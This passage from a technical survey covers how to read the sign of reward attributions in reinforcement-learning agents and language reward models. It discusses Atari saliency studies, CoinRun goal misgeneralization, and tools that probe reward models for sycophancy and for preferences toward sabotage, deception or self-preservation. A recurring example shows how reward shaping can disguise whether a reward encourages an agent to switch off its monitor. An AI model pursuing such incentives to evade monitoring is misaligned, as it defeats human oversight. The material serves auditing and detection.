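Michaud and colleagues consider attribution methods a poor fit for rewards because these methods treat all changes in a network's output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 greatly changes the output but leaves the best policy unchanged. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the output but can change what the agent does.

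Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which changes to a reward never affect the optimal policy. One is a positive linear transformation, such as doubling every reward. The other is potential-based shaping, which adds the following amount to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, shrinks future rewards at each step. Shaping adds a state's potential when the agent enters it and subtracts the same discounted amount when the agent leaves. Over a long episode, these terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent cannot change where it started, so all policies gain or lose the same amount. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change can make the resulting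 policy suboptimal in some environment.

Shaping can reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose an agent can switch its monitor on or off at each step. Let d be 1 if the monitor is off before a step and 0 if it is on, and let d′ be the same value after the step. The original reward is −2d′, so the agent loses 2 on every step that ends with the monitor off. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 4d, the shaped reward is −2d′ + 0.9 × 4d′ − 4d, or 1.6d′ − 4d. The table gives the total discounted reward for an agent that starts with the monitor on.

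| Behaviour | Reward −2d′ | Reward 1.6d′ − 4d |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the monitor on | 0 | 0 |
| Switches it off for one step, then on again | −2 | 1.6 − 3.6 = −2 |
| Switches it off permanently | −20 | 1.6 − 21.6 = −20 |

The two rewards discourage switching off the monitor equally, but their gradients with respect to d′ are −2 and +1.6. An auditor who looked only at the step where the agent switches off the monitor would see the second reward rise and might conclude that it encourages switching off the monitor. Shaping can also make a reward that does encourage this look like a penalty at that step. The problem does not arise when a model scores a complete answer once, as reward models for language usually do, because no later step can cancel the score.

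One possible solution is to simplify the reward before interpreting it. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search the shaped versions of a reward for the one easiest to read. They train a small network to choose the potential that minimizes either the average absolute reward or the fluctuation between consecutive steps. In the monitor example, if the four combinations of d and d′ are equally common, the average absolute reward is 1 for the original and 2 for the shaped version. Using any other multiple of d as the potential gives an average of at least 1, so the search would recover the original reward and its negative sign.

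Jenner and Gleave tested this on a 10-by-10 grid. They disguised simple rewards with several kinds of shaping, including random shaping, and their method recovered something close to the originals. It worked less well on rewards that networks had learned from demonstrations or preferences, which stayed noisy on the grid. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the simplified rewards were noisy but considerably clearer than the learned ones. Shaping cannot create or remove this kind of noise, so Jenner and Gleave think it probably reflects real errors in the learned reward. They also warn that equivalent rewards can still produce different agents in practice, because shaping can make training easier or harder.

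### The score display in Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues also trained reward networks on two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. Each network received the four latest screens and predicted whether the player had just scored. To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers blurred one part of the screen at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the ball mattered most. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display mattered most. Seaquest updates this display at the same moment it gives the reward, so the network could detect a reward just from a change in the digits. Breakout updates its display one step later, so the network couldn't use it this way.

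An unsigned map was enough to reveal this shortcut, because the researchers only needed to know which part of the screen the network used. The map was less useful for predicting what would happen if the display were removed. Removing it did not change the Breakout network's output but made the Seaquest network's output much noisier. The researchers then trained agents on the true and learned rewards, with and without the display, and measured the true reward each agent collected.

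| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

Agents trained on the learned reward did worse than agents trained on the true reward in every case. In Seaquest, they earned 41% as much with the display and 58% as much without it. Removing the display took away the network's most important input, but its noisy predictions were still good enough to train an agent.

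### Saliency maps for Atari agents

The blurring method comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to agents instead of rewards. Each agent is a network with two outputs. The actor scores each action, and the score determines how likely the agent is to choose it. The critic estimates the value of the current state, which is the total future reward the agent will collect from there. The critic helps train the actor but does not choose actions.

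Greydanus and colleagues blur a small spot on the screen, which makes the position of anything there uncertain, and run the network again. If I is the original screen and I′ the blurred one, the spot's saliency for the critic and the actor is:

S_V = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

S_π = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

V is the estimated value, and π is the list of action scores before the network converts them to probabilities. They repeat this for spots five pixels apart and colour the screen accordingly, usually red for the critic and blue for the actor.

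Both formulas discard the direction of the change. Suppose a screen in the shooting game Space Invaders has a value of 10. An alien's saliency is 2 whether blurring it lowers the value to 8 or raises it to 12, even though the alien was probably a target worth points in the first case and a threat in the second.

Another problem is that the actor's formula can be positive when the policy has not changed. Adding 1 to every action's score leaves the probabilities the same, but with six actions the saliency is ½ × 6 = 3.

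The maps work well when the only question is where the relevant information is. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on screens with a row of "hint pixels" that encoded an expert's preferred action, and others on screens with random pixels in the same place. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. The researchers also showed videos of one agent of each kind to 31 students. The share of students who judged the agent that ignored the hints to have the more robust strategy was 35.5% without the maps and 58.1% with them.

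A low score can be informative too. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the player must avoid ghosts, saliency maps showed that a weak agent was not tracking the ghosts. Greydanus and colleagues then examined the rewards and found that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty.

They also used the maps to infer strategies. Just before a winning shot in Pong, the actor responded to little besides its own paddle, so they concluded that the agent had memorized a sequence of moves that beat this particular opponent. In Breakout, the critic began to respond to the far left of the brick wall and continued for 70 frames. They took this as a sign that the agent was digging a tunnel there, a well-known strategy that lets the ball bounce along the top of the wall.

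### Testing explanations by changing the game

Such explanations were common but rarely tested. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three had additional experimental support.

Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations of this kind in versions of Atari games where they could move objects or change the score. They produced maps with three methods, including gradients and the blurring method.

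- **Tunnels in Breakout.** If an agent aims at tunnels, a tunnel should stay salient when the whole wall moves sideways. The saliency instead became weaker when they moved the bricks left and stronger when they moved them right. When they mirrored the wall, the ball and the paddle, the original pattern did not reappear on the other side. The saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's location.
- **The score in Amidar.** In this maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used it to find its way. They froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The correlation between the changes in reward and in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27, and only one of the correlations was statistically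 significant.
- **Enemies in Amidar.** Enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlation between distance and saliency was between −0.06 and 0.04 for all five enemies.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but cannot confirm them. The third case has a further problem because the scores are squared and so have no sign. Even if nearby enemies had been more salient, the scores would not have shown whether the agent chased or avoided them.

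### Good news and bad news in CoinRun

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) kept the sign of each feature's effect in *Understanding RL Vision*, which studies an agent that plays CoinRun. In this game the player avoids enemies, lava and buzzsaws to collect a coin at the end of each level. The coin is the only source of reward, so the value function estimates the probability that the agent will finish the level, slightly discounted for the time it takes.

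Hilton and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a middle layer of the network instead of to the pixels, with a baseline of zero for every activation in that layer. Because the layer contains detectors for objects, a positive score means that a detected object raised the estimate, not that a brighter pixel would. They call positive scores "good news" and negative scores "bad news", and show them on separate maps.

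They next grouped the layer's 32 channels into a few recognizable features using non-negative matrix factorization, which does not accept negative numbers. To keep the signs, they separated the positive and negative parts of the scores and gave both to the method as separate data. Taking absolute values would also have removed the negative numbers, but it would have lost the direction.

The resulting features included coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and a mixture of the agent itself and enemies moving right. Coins usually had positive scores and enemies negative ones. The signed scores also helped explain errors. In one frame the value rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another it dropped from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. An unsigned map would have marked both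 places without showing which mistake raised the value.

Some scores had unexpected signs. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive score at one position and a negative score right beside it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations between features cause this. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so if the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 point for each. It could also add 3 points for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, like the models a + b and 3a − b in the discussion of tabular data. In that case, the negative score for walls would accurately describe the network.

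To check that the agent used these features, Hilton and colleagues changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored one feature. They then ran the edited agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it collided with when it failed. For comparison, they ran the original agent on levels with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of levels failed for each reason.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
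|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing a feature made the agent collide with the corresponding object far more often and had little effect on its other abilities. The increase in collisions shows the feature's direction as well as its importance, because removing a feature that attracted the agent to buzzsaws should have reduced collisions. However, the agent hit far more buzzsaws when they were invisible than when the feature was removed, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

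The collisions show what the actor does with a feature, while the maps describe the critic. The two agreed for buzzsaws and enemies, which usually lowered the value and which the agent avoided, but this agreement is not guaranteed.

### When the coin moves

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place, next to the wall at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated the result. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent.

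Langosco and colleagues computed the critic's gradient with respect to each pixel to find out what it valued. Their maps showed positive influence in blue and negative influence in red, but they found the signs hard to interpret because buzzsaws sometimes seemed to have a positive influence. They therefore relied on the magnitude, which was large for the end wall and occasionally for the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. They could conclude only that the wall seemed more important than the coin.

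Part of the confusion may come from using pixel gradients, which can be negative on an object that raises the output, as with the black dog's fur. Hilton and colleagues avoided this problem by attributing the value to object detectors instead of pixels, but they also found some unexpected signs.

Langosco and colleagues got a clearer answer from a direct comparison. They averaged the critic's value over 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Because a difference in value has a sign, this comparison would have shown whether the coin raised or lowered the critic's value.

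Even a perfectly accurate signed map of the critic's value function would have led an auditor to predict the wrong behaviour in another test, in which the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed it should have stopped there or turned back, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

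Training on more varied levels reduced the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents ignored it much less often.

### Later work on agents

Some newer methods measure effects more closely tied to the agent's choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes SARFA, which bases a feature's saliency on how specifically it affects the value of the action being explained. Another method measures changes in the advantage, which is how much more reward an action leads to than the policy's average choice in the same state.

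Shaping does not change the advantage, because it lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), which cancels when one value is subtracted from another. In the monitor example, if an agent normally keeps the monitor on, switching it off for one step has an advantage of −2 under both rewards, even though the immediate reward is −2 in one case and +1.6 in the other. Auditors can therefore judge what a reward encourages better from the sign of the advantage than from the sign of the reward at a single step.

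Unsigned gradients are still used for tasks that do not need a direction. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the gradient of the value function, keeps the pixels where its magnitude is largest and masks the rest. The resulting images help the agent learn to represent the parts of a scene that matter for its task. The gradient's sign is not needed because pixels that signal danger are as useful for this as pixels that signal reward.

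Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, responded to the criticism from Atrey and colleagues by combining saliency maps with tests of behaviour. They added up the saliency of the pixels in each object and tracked each object's share of the total during training. In Breakout, the bricks' share ended up at about 60% for agents trained with the DQN and QR-DQN algorithms, and about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely at times during training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had little saliency, had no measurable effect on either group.

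They also built versions of Pong with a second ball, which was worth nothing in one version and earned the agent a reward in another. When the agents could reach only one of the two balls, they mostly chose the one with the larger share of saliency. Agents trained with the worthless ball still hit it sometimes, which matched the saliency it had kept. The experiment supports using saliency to predict which objects affect behaviour. But no version included a ball that the agent should avoid, so the experiment could not have shown whether a large share of saliency means that the agent seeks an object or avoids it.

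Researchers who test saliency methods on agents also lack a known correct answer to check the results against. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) take a step towards providing one by rebuilding the Atari console in software that supports gradients. Both of their versions exactly reproduce an established emulator's memory and screen on all 64 games they tested. A researcher can compute a gradient from a pixel back to the joystick or to a byte of the game's program, then compare it with the known mechanism.

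However, the gradients depend partly on design choices. A digital machine's steps are all-or-nothing and have no useful gradient, so Maier and colleagues keep the exact output but substitute gradients from a smoothed version. So far they have demonstrated the approach only with a qualitative study of how the joystick affects the screen. The known mechanism is also the console's, so it does not reveal what a trained agent values.

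## Inside language reward models

Language reward models end in a weighted sum, so an auditor with the model's weights can split a reward into positive and negative parts.

### Splitting a reward into signed parts

After reading a prompt and an answer, the network holds a vector h at the final token. The reward head turns it into the reward:

r = w·h + b

Here w is the head's weight vector, b is a constant, and w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. The vector h is itself a sum. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs, aₗ and mₗ for layer ℓ, to the residual stream, which starts as a vector e. So h = e + Σ(aₗ + mₗ), and the reward is

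r = w·e + Σ(w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + b

Each term has a sign. Suppose a model has one layer and two-entry vectors, with w = (1, −2) and b = 0.5.

| Part | Vector | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 0) | +1 |
| Attention block | (3, 1) | +1 |
| MLP block | (−1, 2) | −5 |
| Constant | | +0.5 |
| Total | (3, 3) | −2.5 |

These contributions use a baseline of zero, which may not suit the question. If the MLP block contributes −5 to the reward for the answer people preferred and −8 to the reward for the one they rejected, it lowers both but favours the preferred answer by 3.

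The split is less exact in real models, because most of them rescale h just before the reward head. Llama models, for example, divide h by its size and multiply each entry by a learned number called a gain. The library *reward-lens* takes w from the reward head and treats the rescaling as already absorbed into it. This can reverse the sign of a contribution. With gains of 0.5 and 1, the attention block above contributes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 instead of +1. An auditor can avoid this by multiplying the gains into w first. Dividing by the size of h cannot change a sign within one answer, but it can distort a comparison between two answers whose vectors differ in size.

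Some models also lack a single w. ArmoRM, a public reward model, scores 19 objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. *reward-lens* approximates w with the plain average of the 19 directions. Suppose a block adds 1 to one objective and subtracts 2 from another. The plain average of these two changes is −0.5, but if the prompt gives the objectives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the block raises the reward by 0.4.

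### Opposite signs in two reward models

Mohammed Suhail Nadaf, who wrote *reward-lens*, used it to compare ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward, another public model of about the same size. Both models have 32 layers, so the split gives 64 blocks in each. On about 695 pairs of answers per model, the last MLP block was almost always among the ten largest contributors. Nadaf ranked the blocks by absolute contribution, so this count does not show which answer the block favoured.

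A separate set of tests did keep the sign. Nadaf changed one property of an answer, such as its tone, and recorded the change in reward. The table gives Cohen's d, which here is the average change in reward divided by the standard deviation of those changes. A positive number means the edit raised the reward on average.

| Change to the answer | Skywork | ArmoRM | Pairs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
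| Three to four times longer | −1.13 | −0.02 | 3 |
| Confident instead of hedged | −2.08 | +2.40 | 2 |
| Headings and bullets instead of prose | −0.95 | +0.91 | 2 |
| Flattering agreement instead of an honest correction | −5.82 | −11.92 | 2 |

Skywork appears to penalize confident, formatted answers and ArmoRM appears to reward them, so language models trained on the two would learn different styles. Without the signs, the two reward models would look almost the same on confidence (2.08 and 2.40) and formatting (0.95 and 0.91).

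But two pairs are very little evidence. For confidence, the scores are large enough to show that both pairs moved the same way in each model. If coin tosses decided which way each pair moved, there would still be a one in eight chance that the pairs agreed within each model and the two models moved in opposite directions. For formatting, it is uncertain whether the pairs agreed at all. With two pairs, a score of 0.95 means that they moved the same way if the standard deviation was calculated with one common formula, and opposite ways if it was calculated with another.

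Cohen's d is also a poor measure of how large the changes are. Changes of −1.0 and −1.1 give a score of about −15, while changes of −2 and −10 give about −1, because the score is further from zero when the pairs change by similar amounts. Nadaf calls the results directional and recommends at least 30 pairs per property. The documentation of *reward-lens* shows sample output for the same Skywork model with positive scores for length, confidence and formatting, although the measured scores are negative. The sample is presumably only meant to illustrate the format, but a user could mistake it for a result.

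*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the opposite sign for confidence in newer Skywork models. It tested five reward models, three of them from Skywork's second generation. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with an admission of uncertainty. The models and the wording differ from Nadaf's, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but the larger study is much better evidence about how current reward models score hedging. The sign for length varied between models. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalized them, probably because their developers had tried to remove the earlier bias.

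A single average can also hide differences between prompts, since a model can penalize agreement on average and still reward it in a third of cases. Nadaf's two pairs suggest that Skywork strongly penalizes flattery. Fein and colleagues took questions that each model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The newer Skywork model built on Llama favored the user's wrong suggestion on 31% of them, and the five models ranged from 24% to 63%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports the proportion of prompts on which agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, based on 64 answers of each kind per prompt.

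### A risk score that partly ignores direction

One tool in *reward-lens* comes close to answering the auditor's question. It compares the rewards for aligned and misaligned answers in six areas, including sabotage, deception and self-preservation, and combines the results into a risk score between 0 and 1. The average preference for misaligned answers contributes up to 0.4. The other 0.6 depends on how strongly the results in different areas are correlated, regardless of whether the model prefers aligned or misaligned answers.

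Skywork scored 1.00 and ArmoRM 0.60. A model with no average preference for misaligned answers would also score 0.60 if its correlations were at their maximum. Correlations easily reach the maximum because the tool has only one to three pairs per area, and two lists that each contain two different numbers always have a correlation of +1 or −1. A model that rejected misaligned answers in every area could therefore get a high score for rejecting them consistently.

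The part of the score that does measure preference depends on the model's scale. It reaches its maximum at 0.2 reward units, but typical gaps between good and bad answers are 4 to 10 units for Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. The same relative preference would count fully for Skywork and hardly at all for ArmoRM. Nadaf does not rely on the absolute scores but thinks the ranking of the two models may hold in a larger sample. The difference in scale is a reason to doubt the ranking too. An auditor would learn more from the six signed preferences than from the scores.

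### Concept directions that contradict the answer tests

Nadaf also looked for directions in activation space that represent concepts. To get a direction for confidence, the library takes pairs of confident and less confident texts, subtracts one activation vector from the other, averages the differences and scales the result to length 1. The cosine between this direction and w, called the alignment, is positive if moving along the direction raises the reward. As a causal check, Nadaf added multiples of each direction to the activations and measured the slope of the reward.

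The table compares the slopes with the answer tests. Only the signs are comparable, because the units differ.

| Concept | Skywork slope | Skywork answer test | ArmoRM slope | ArmoRM answer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | +0.766 | −2.08 | +0.0063 | +2.40 |
| Verbosity or length | +0.911 | −1.13 | −0.0032 | −0.02 |
| Agreement or flattery | +1.002 | −5.82 | +0.0034 | −11.92 |

For Skywork, the two signed methods disagree on all three properties. An auditor using only the concept directions would conclude that Skywork rewards confidence, length and agreement, while one using only the answer tests would conclude the opposite.

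The slope test does not settle the matter, because it largely repeats the alignment calculation. By default, the library adds the direction v at the final layer, just before the reward head. Adding αv changes the reward by α(w·v), and since v has length 1, w·v is the length of w times the alignment. Every direction should then give a straight line, with the same ratio of slope to alignment. For Skywork's six concepts this ratio lies between 2.82 and 2.95, and the rescaling before the reward head could explain the small differences. Nadaf takes the straight lines as strong evidence that the model represents the concepts as directions, but a random direction would also give a straight line. The test would be more informative at an earlier layer, where the rest of the network could respond to the change.

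For ArmoRM, the ratio varies from 0.046 to 0.10 because the averaged w only approximates how the model computes its reward. The slope test does add some evidence here, and the sign of the slope matches the sign of the alignment for all six concepts.

Skywork's results also give reason to doubt the directions themselves. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both have positive slopes (+0.766 and +0.711). One explanation is that the example texts differed in more than the intended concept. Suppose a model has one entry for confidence and one for quality, with w = (−1, 1), so it penalizes confidence. If the confident examples were also better written than the texts they were compared with, the average difference might be (1, 2), which changes the reward by −1 + 2 = +1. If the hedging examples were better written too, their difference might be (−1, 2), which changes it by 1 + 2 = +3.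 Both concepts would seem to raise the reward because both directions include quality.

Nadaf explains one of the contradictions differently, suggesting that Skywork rewards substantive agreement but penalizes flattery. That is plausible, but Nadaf did not test it, and it does not explain the results for confidence and length.

The choice between these explanations matters because Nadaf proposes using such directions to edit reward models, for example by removing the agreement direction from Skywork's w. If that direction mostly encodes quality, the edit would make the model worse at recognizing good answers without making flattery less rewarding. The answer tests better predict what training will encourage, provided they use enough pairs, because a language model in training can change only its text, and the tests measure how the whole reward model responds to such changes.

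### Attribution compared with patching

The split shows how much each block adds directly to the final sum, but not what would happen if the block behaved differently, because later blocks use its output. Nadaf measured the effect of such changes with activation patching, replacing each block's activations for the preferred answer with those for the rejected one. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a block's contribution and the size of its patching effect, for one pair of answers per category.

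| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLP blocks had the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 reward units), but patching the first two had the largest effects (30.31 and 11.53). Nadaf's explanation is that other blocks can compensate for a patched block near the output, whereas the whole network depends on the early layers.

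The patching method may exaggerate the effect of early layers. The two answers have different words, so words at the same position need not correspond. Replacing the first block's output may scramble the text rather than transfer the preference. An effect of 30 units fits this explanation, since the average gap between preferred and rejected answers in this category is only 6.4.

Nadaf rightly concludes that attribution should not replace patching for causal claims, but the experiment compared absolute values, so it did not test direction. Suppose three blocks have contributions of +5, +2 and +1 and patching effects of −5, −2 and −1. The correlation between absolute values would be perfect even though every sign was wrong. The signs could also agree when the sizes do not, as partly happened in Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiments, where a probe's raw weights predicted direction much better than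 importance.

Checking this would take little extra work because the library already stores signed values for both measures. On either measure, a positive value means that the block supports the preferred answer. An auditor could count how many of the 64 blocks have the same sign on both. About 32 would match if the signs were independent and evenly split.

### Features with a fixed sign

Even a correct sign for a block is hard to use, because a block does many things at once. A sparse autoencoder offers smaller parts. It approximates h as Σfᵢdᵢ + c, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is and c is a constant vector. Substituting this into the reward formula gives

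r ≈ Σfᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·c + b

If the reward weights are w = (1, −2) and a feature has the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), then w·d = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so an activation of 3 lowers the reward by 3. In the usual designs an activation cannot be negative, so this feature lowers the reward whenever it is active. The sign of its effect does not depend on the answer or on a choice of baseline.

The formula applies to features of the final layer. At an earlier layer, w·d covers only the feature's direct effect, which later blocks may reverse. The approximation's error could also contain something the auditor cares about. *reward-lens* includes software for this analysis, but Nadaf has not yet run it on a reward model.

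In an earlier project, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann measured the effects of features at middle layers. They trained autoencoders on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, used gradients to pick the 300 features that seemed to matter most, then removed these one at a time and recorded the change in reward. A feature for "I don't know" lowered the reward, and in one example removing it raised the reward from 4.79 to 6.02. Features for repeated text and web addresses also lowered the reward, while features for thanking the user and telling the user "you're right" raised it.

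Riggs and Brinkmann then checked the signs by editing answers. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its reward, and so did admitting an error and saying that the user was right. An answer with an invented web address scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. The edits confirmed the directions, but removing the features often closed only part of the gap in reward, even when they removed several related features together. An auditor who found one feature for a behaviour could therefore have the right sign but underestimate the effect. Riggs and Brinkmann also examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps, out of about 155,000, so they could have missed features that matter in the other pairs.

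### A reward model built from signed features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the approximation by making the features part of the model. They build their model, SARM, in two stages:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, using the last token of each sentence so that features describe whole sentences. The version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 65,000 features, of which 192 can be active at once.
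2. Discard the layers above, attach a reward head directly to the features, and train the head and the lower layers on 80,000 pairs of answers. The part of the autoencoder that computes the features stays fixed.

The reward is then exactly Σzᵢwᵢ, where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. No later layer can change the result, so the sign of wᵢ is the sign of the feature's direct effect. To find out what each feature means, Zhang and colleagues ran SARM on a separate data set and asked GPT-4o to describe the texts that activated it. They give four main examples.

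| Feature | Description | Weight × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |

All four signs are what a developer would want, but Zhang and colleagues present them as case studies and do not report how many of the features have a sign that fits the feature's description. An auditor would be most interested in the exceptions, such as a feature for harmful advice with a positive weight.

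The feature descriptions are also less certain than the signs of the weights. The texts that activate the "ethical considerations" feature include an offer to answer further questions, and those that activate the "derogatory" feature include a mild joke about nationalities in a bar and advice to live frugally under an alias. If the first feature detects polite closing phrases instead of ethical considerations, its positive weight would show that SARM rewards politeness.

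Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could control SARM through a feature. They found the feature most associated with safety using a method from *SAFER* (2025), which compares activations on chosen and rejected answers, and then multiplied that feature's weight by a constant. Rewards for good answers to safety questions rose, while rewards for all other answers barely changed.

Multiplying a positive weight by a number above 1 must raise the reward wherever the feature is active, so the formula guarantees the direction of this shift. The result is informative only about where the feature was active, and even that is uncertain because the comparison group combined bad answers to safety questions with every answer to other questions. If the feature had also raised the rewards for bad safety answers, the much larger number of unrelated answers could have hidden the increase.

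Making the features visible did not reduce overall accuracy. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, compared with 71.8 for the Skywork model tested by Nadaf. It scored lower on safety questions, 91.3 compared with 94.2. Replacing the trained autoencoder with random starting weights reduced the overall score to 68.4, so the learned features help. If SARM had a feature for disabling a monitor, an auditor could read its direction from a single weight. If the behaviour were spread over many features, the auditor would have to find them all and add up their contributions.

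### Sharing a reward among words

Developers also split rewards to speed up training. A language model generates an answer one token at a time but receives the reward only at the end, so training has to determine which tokens contributed to it. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) divide the reward among the tokens using the attention weights in the reward model's last layer, which show how much the final token draws on each earlier one. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If token t has weight αₜ and the total reward is r, the token receives αₜr.

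Multiplying the total reward by each token's attention weight gives every token a reward with the same sign as the total, because attention weights are positive. Suppose an answer earns 5 for fixing a bug and loses 2 for disabling a monitor, for a total of 3. If the bug-fixing passage has an attention weight of 0.4 and the monitor-disabling passage has 0.6, they receive +1.2 and +1.8, so the passage that lowered the reward gets more of the credit.

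This error does not change which answer is best. The shares add up to the original reward, so the answer above still earns 3, while the same answer without the second passage earns 5. Chan and colleagues use a result on shaping from Ng, Harada and Russell to prove that the best policy stays the same. But the model has to compare whole answers to learn that the second passage was a mistake, because the passage itself receives a positive reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest attribution methods with negative scores as an alternative that needs more computation.

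The method still worked well. On a task of writing positive film reviews, it matched the best result of ordinary training in fewer than half as many steps. In a comparison of dialogue models, an automatic judge preferred its answers 69% of the time. Much of the benefit may have come from rewarding every token, regardless of how the reward was divided. In the dialogue task, the average reward during training was 5.78 with a single reward at the end, 6.44 with the reward split equally among tokens, and 6.55 with it split according to attention.

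*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Shapley values, which can be negative. It blanks out parts of an answer, runs the reward model on what remains, and scores each word or phrase by its average effect on the reward. In one example, a film review calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story powerful and moving. The four words of criticism received a total of −3.2, and "moving" received +4.0. Attention-based shares gave most words almost no credit and gave much of it to the final full stop.

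The table shows the average reward of the trained models on new prompts.

| Task | Single reward at the end | Equal shares | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Automatic judges preferred the models trained with Shapley shares to those trained with attention-based shares in 60.3% of comparisons for summaries and 54.9% for dialogue. Negative credit may explain part of this advantage, but the methods also differ in other ways. Shapley shares measure how the whole reward model responds to the text, while attention weights come from one layer and were never meant to measure contribution. To isolate the role of the sign, researchers could train a third model on the absolute Shapley values, rescaled to the same total.

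Shapley shares take a lot of computing because the number of combinations to test doubles with every added word, so Cao and colleagues group words into phrases and test only some of the combinations. With single words as the units, their method gained less reward per hour of computing than attention-based shares, though with phrases it did better. The reward model must also score texts with gaps, which it did not see in training. If it treats a gap as an error, a word could get positive credit just for filling it.

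## Testing reward models by changing the answers

Editing answers and comparing their rewards, as in the tests that contradicted Skywork's concept directions, can show which way a reward model responds without examining its internals. But those tests used only two or three pairs of answers per property. Researchers usually need a language model to write thousands of pairs, and it may fix an answer's spelling while changing its tone. If spelling affects the reward more than tone does, the test can give the wrong sign for tone.

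Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, developed a way to correct for these side effects. The name stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator.

### The average effect of an attribute

Reber and colleagues borrow their target from the statistics of experiments. The average treatment effect (ATE) of an attribute, such as length or positive sentiment, is

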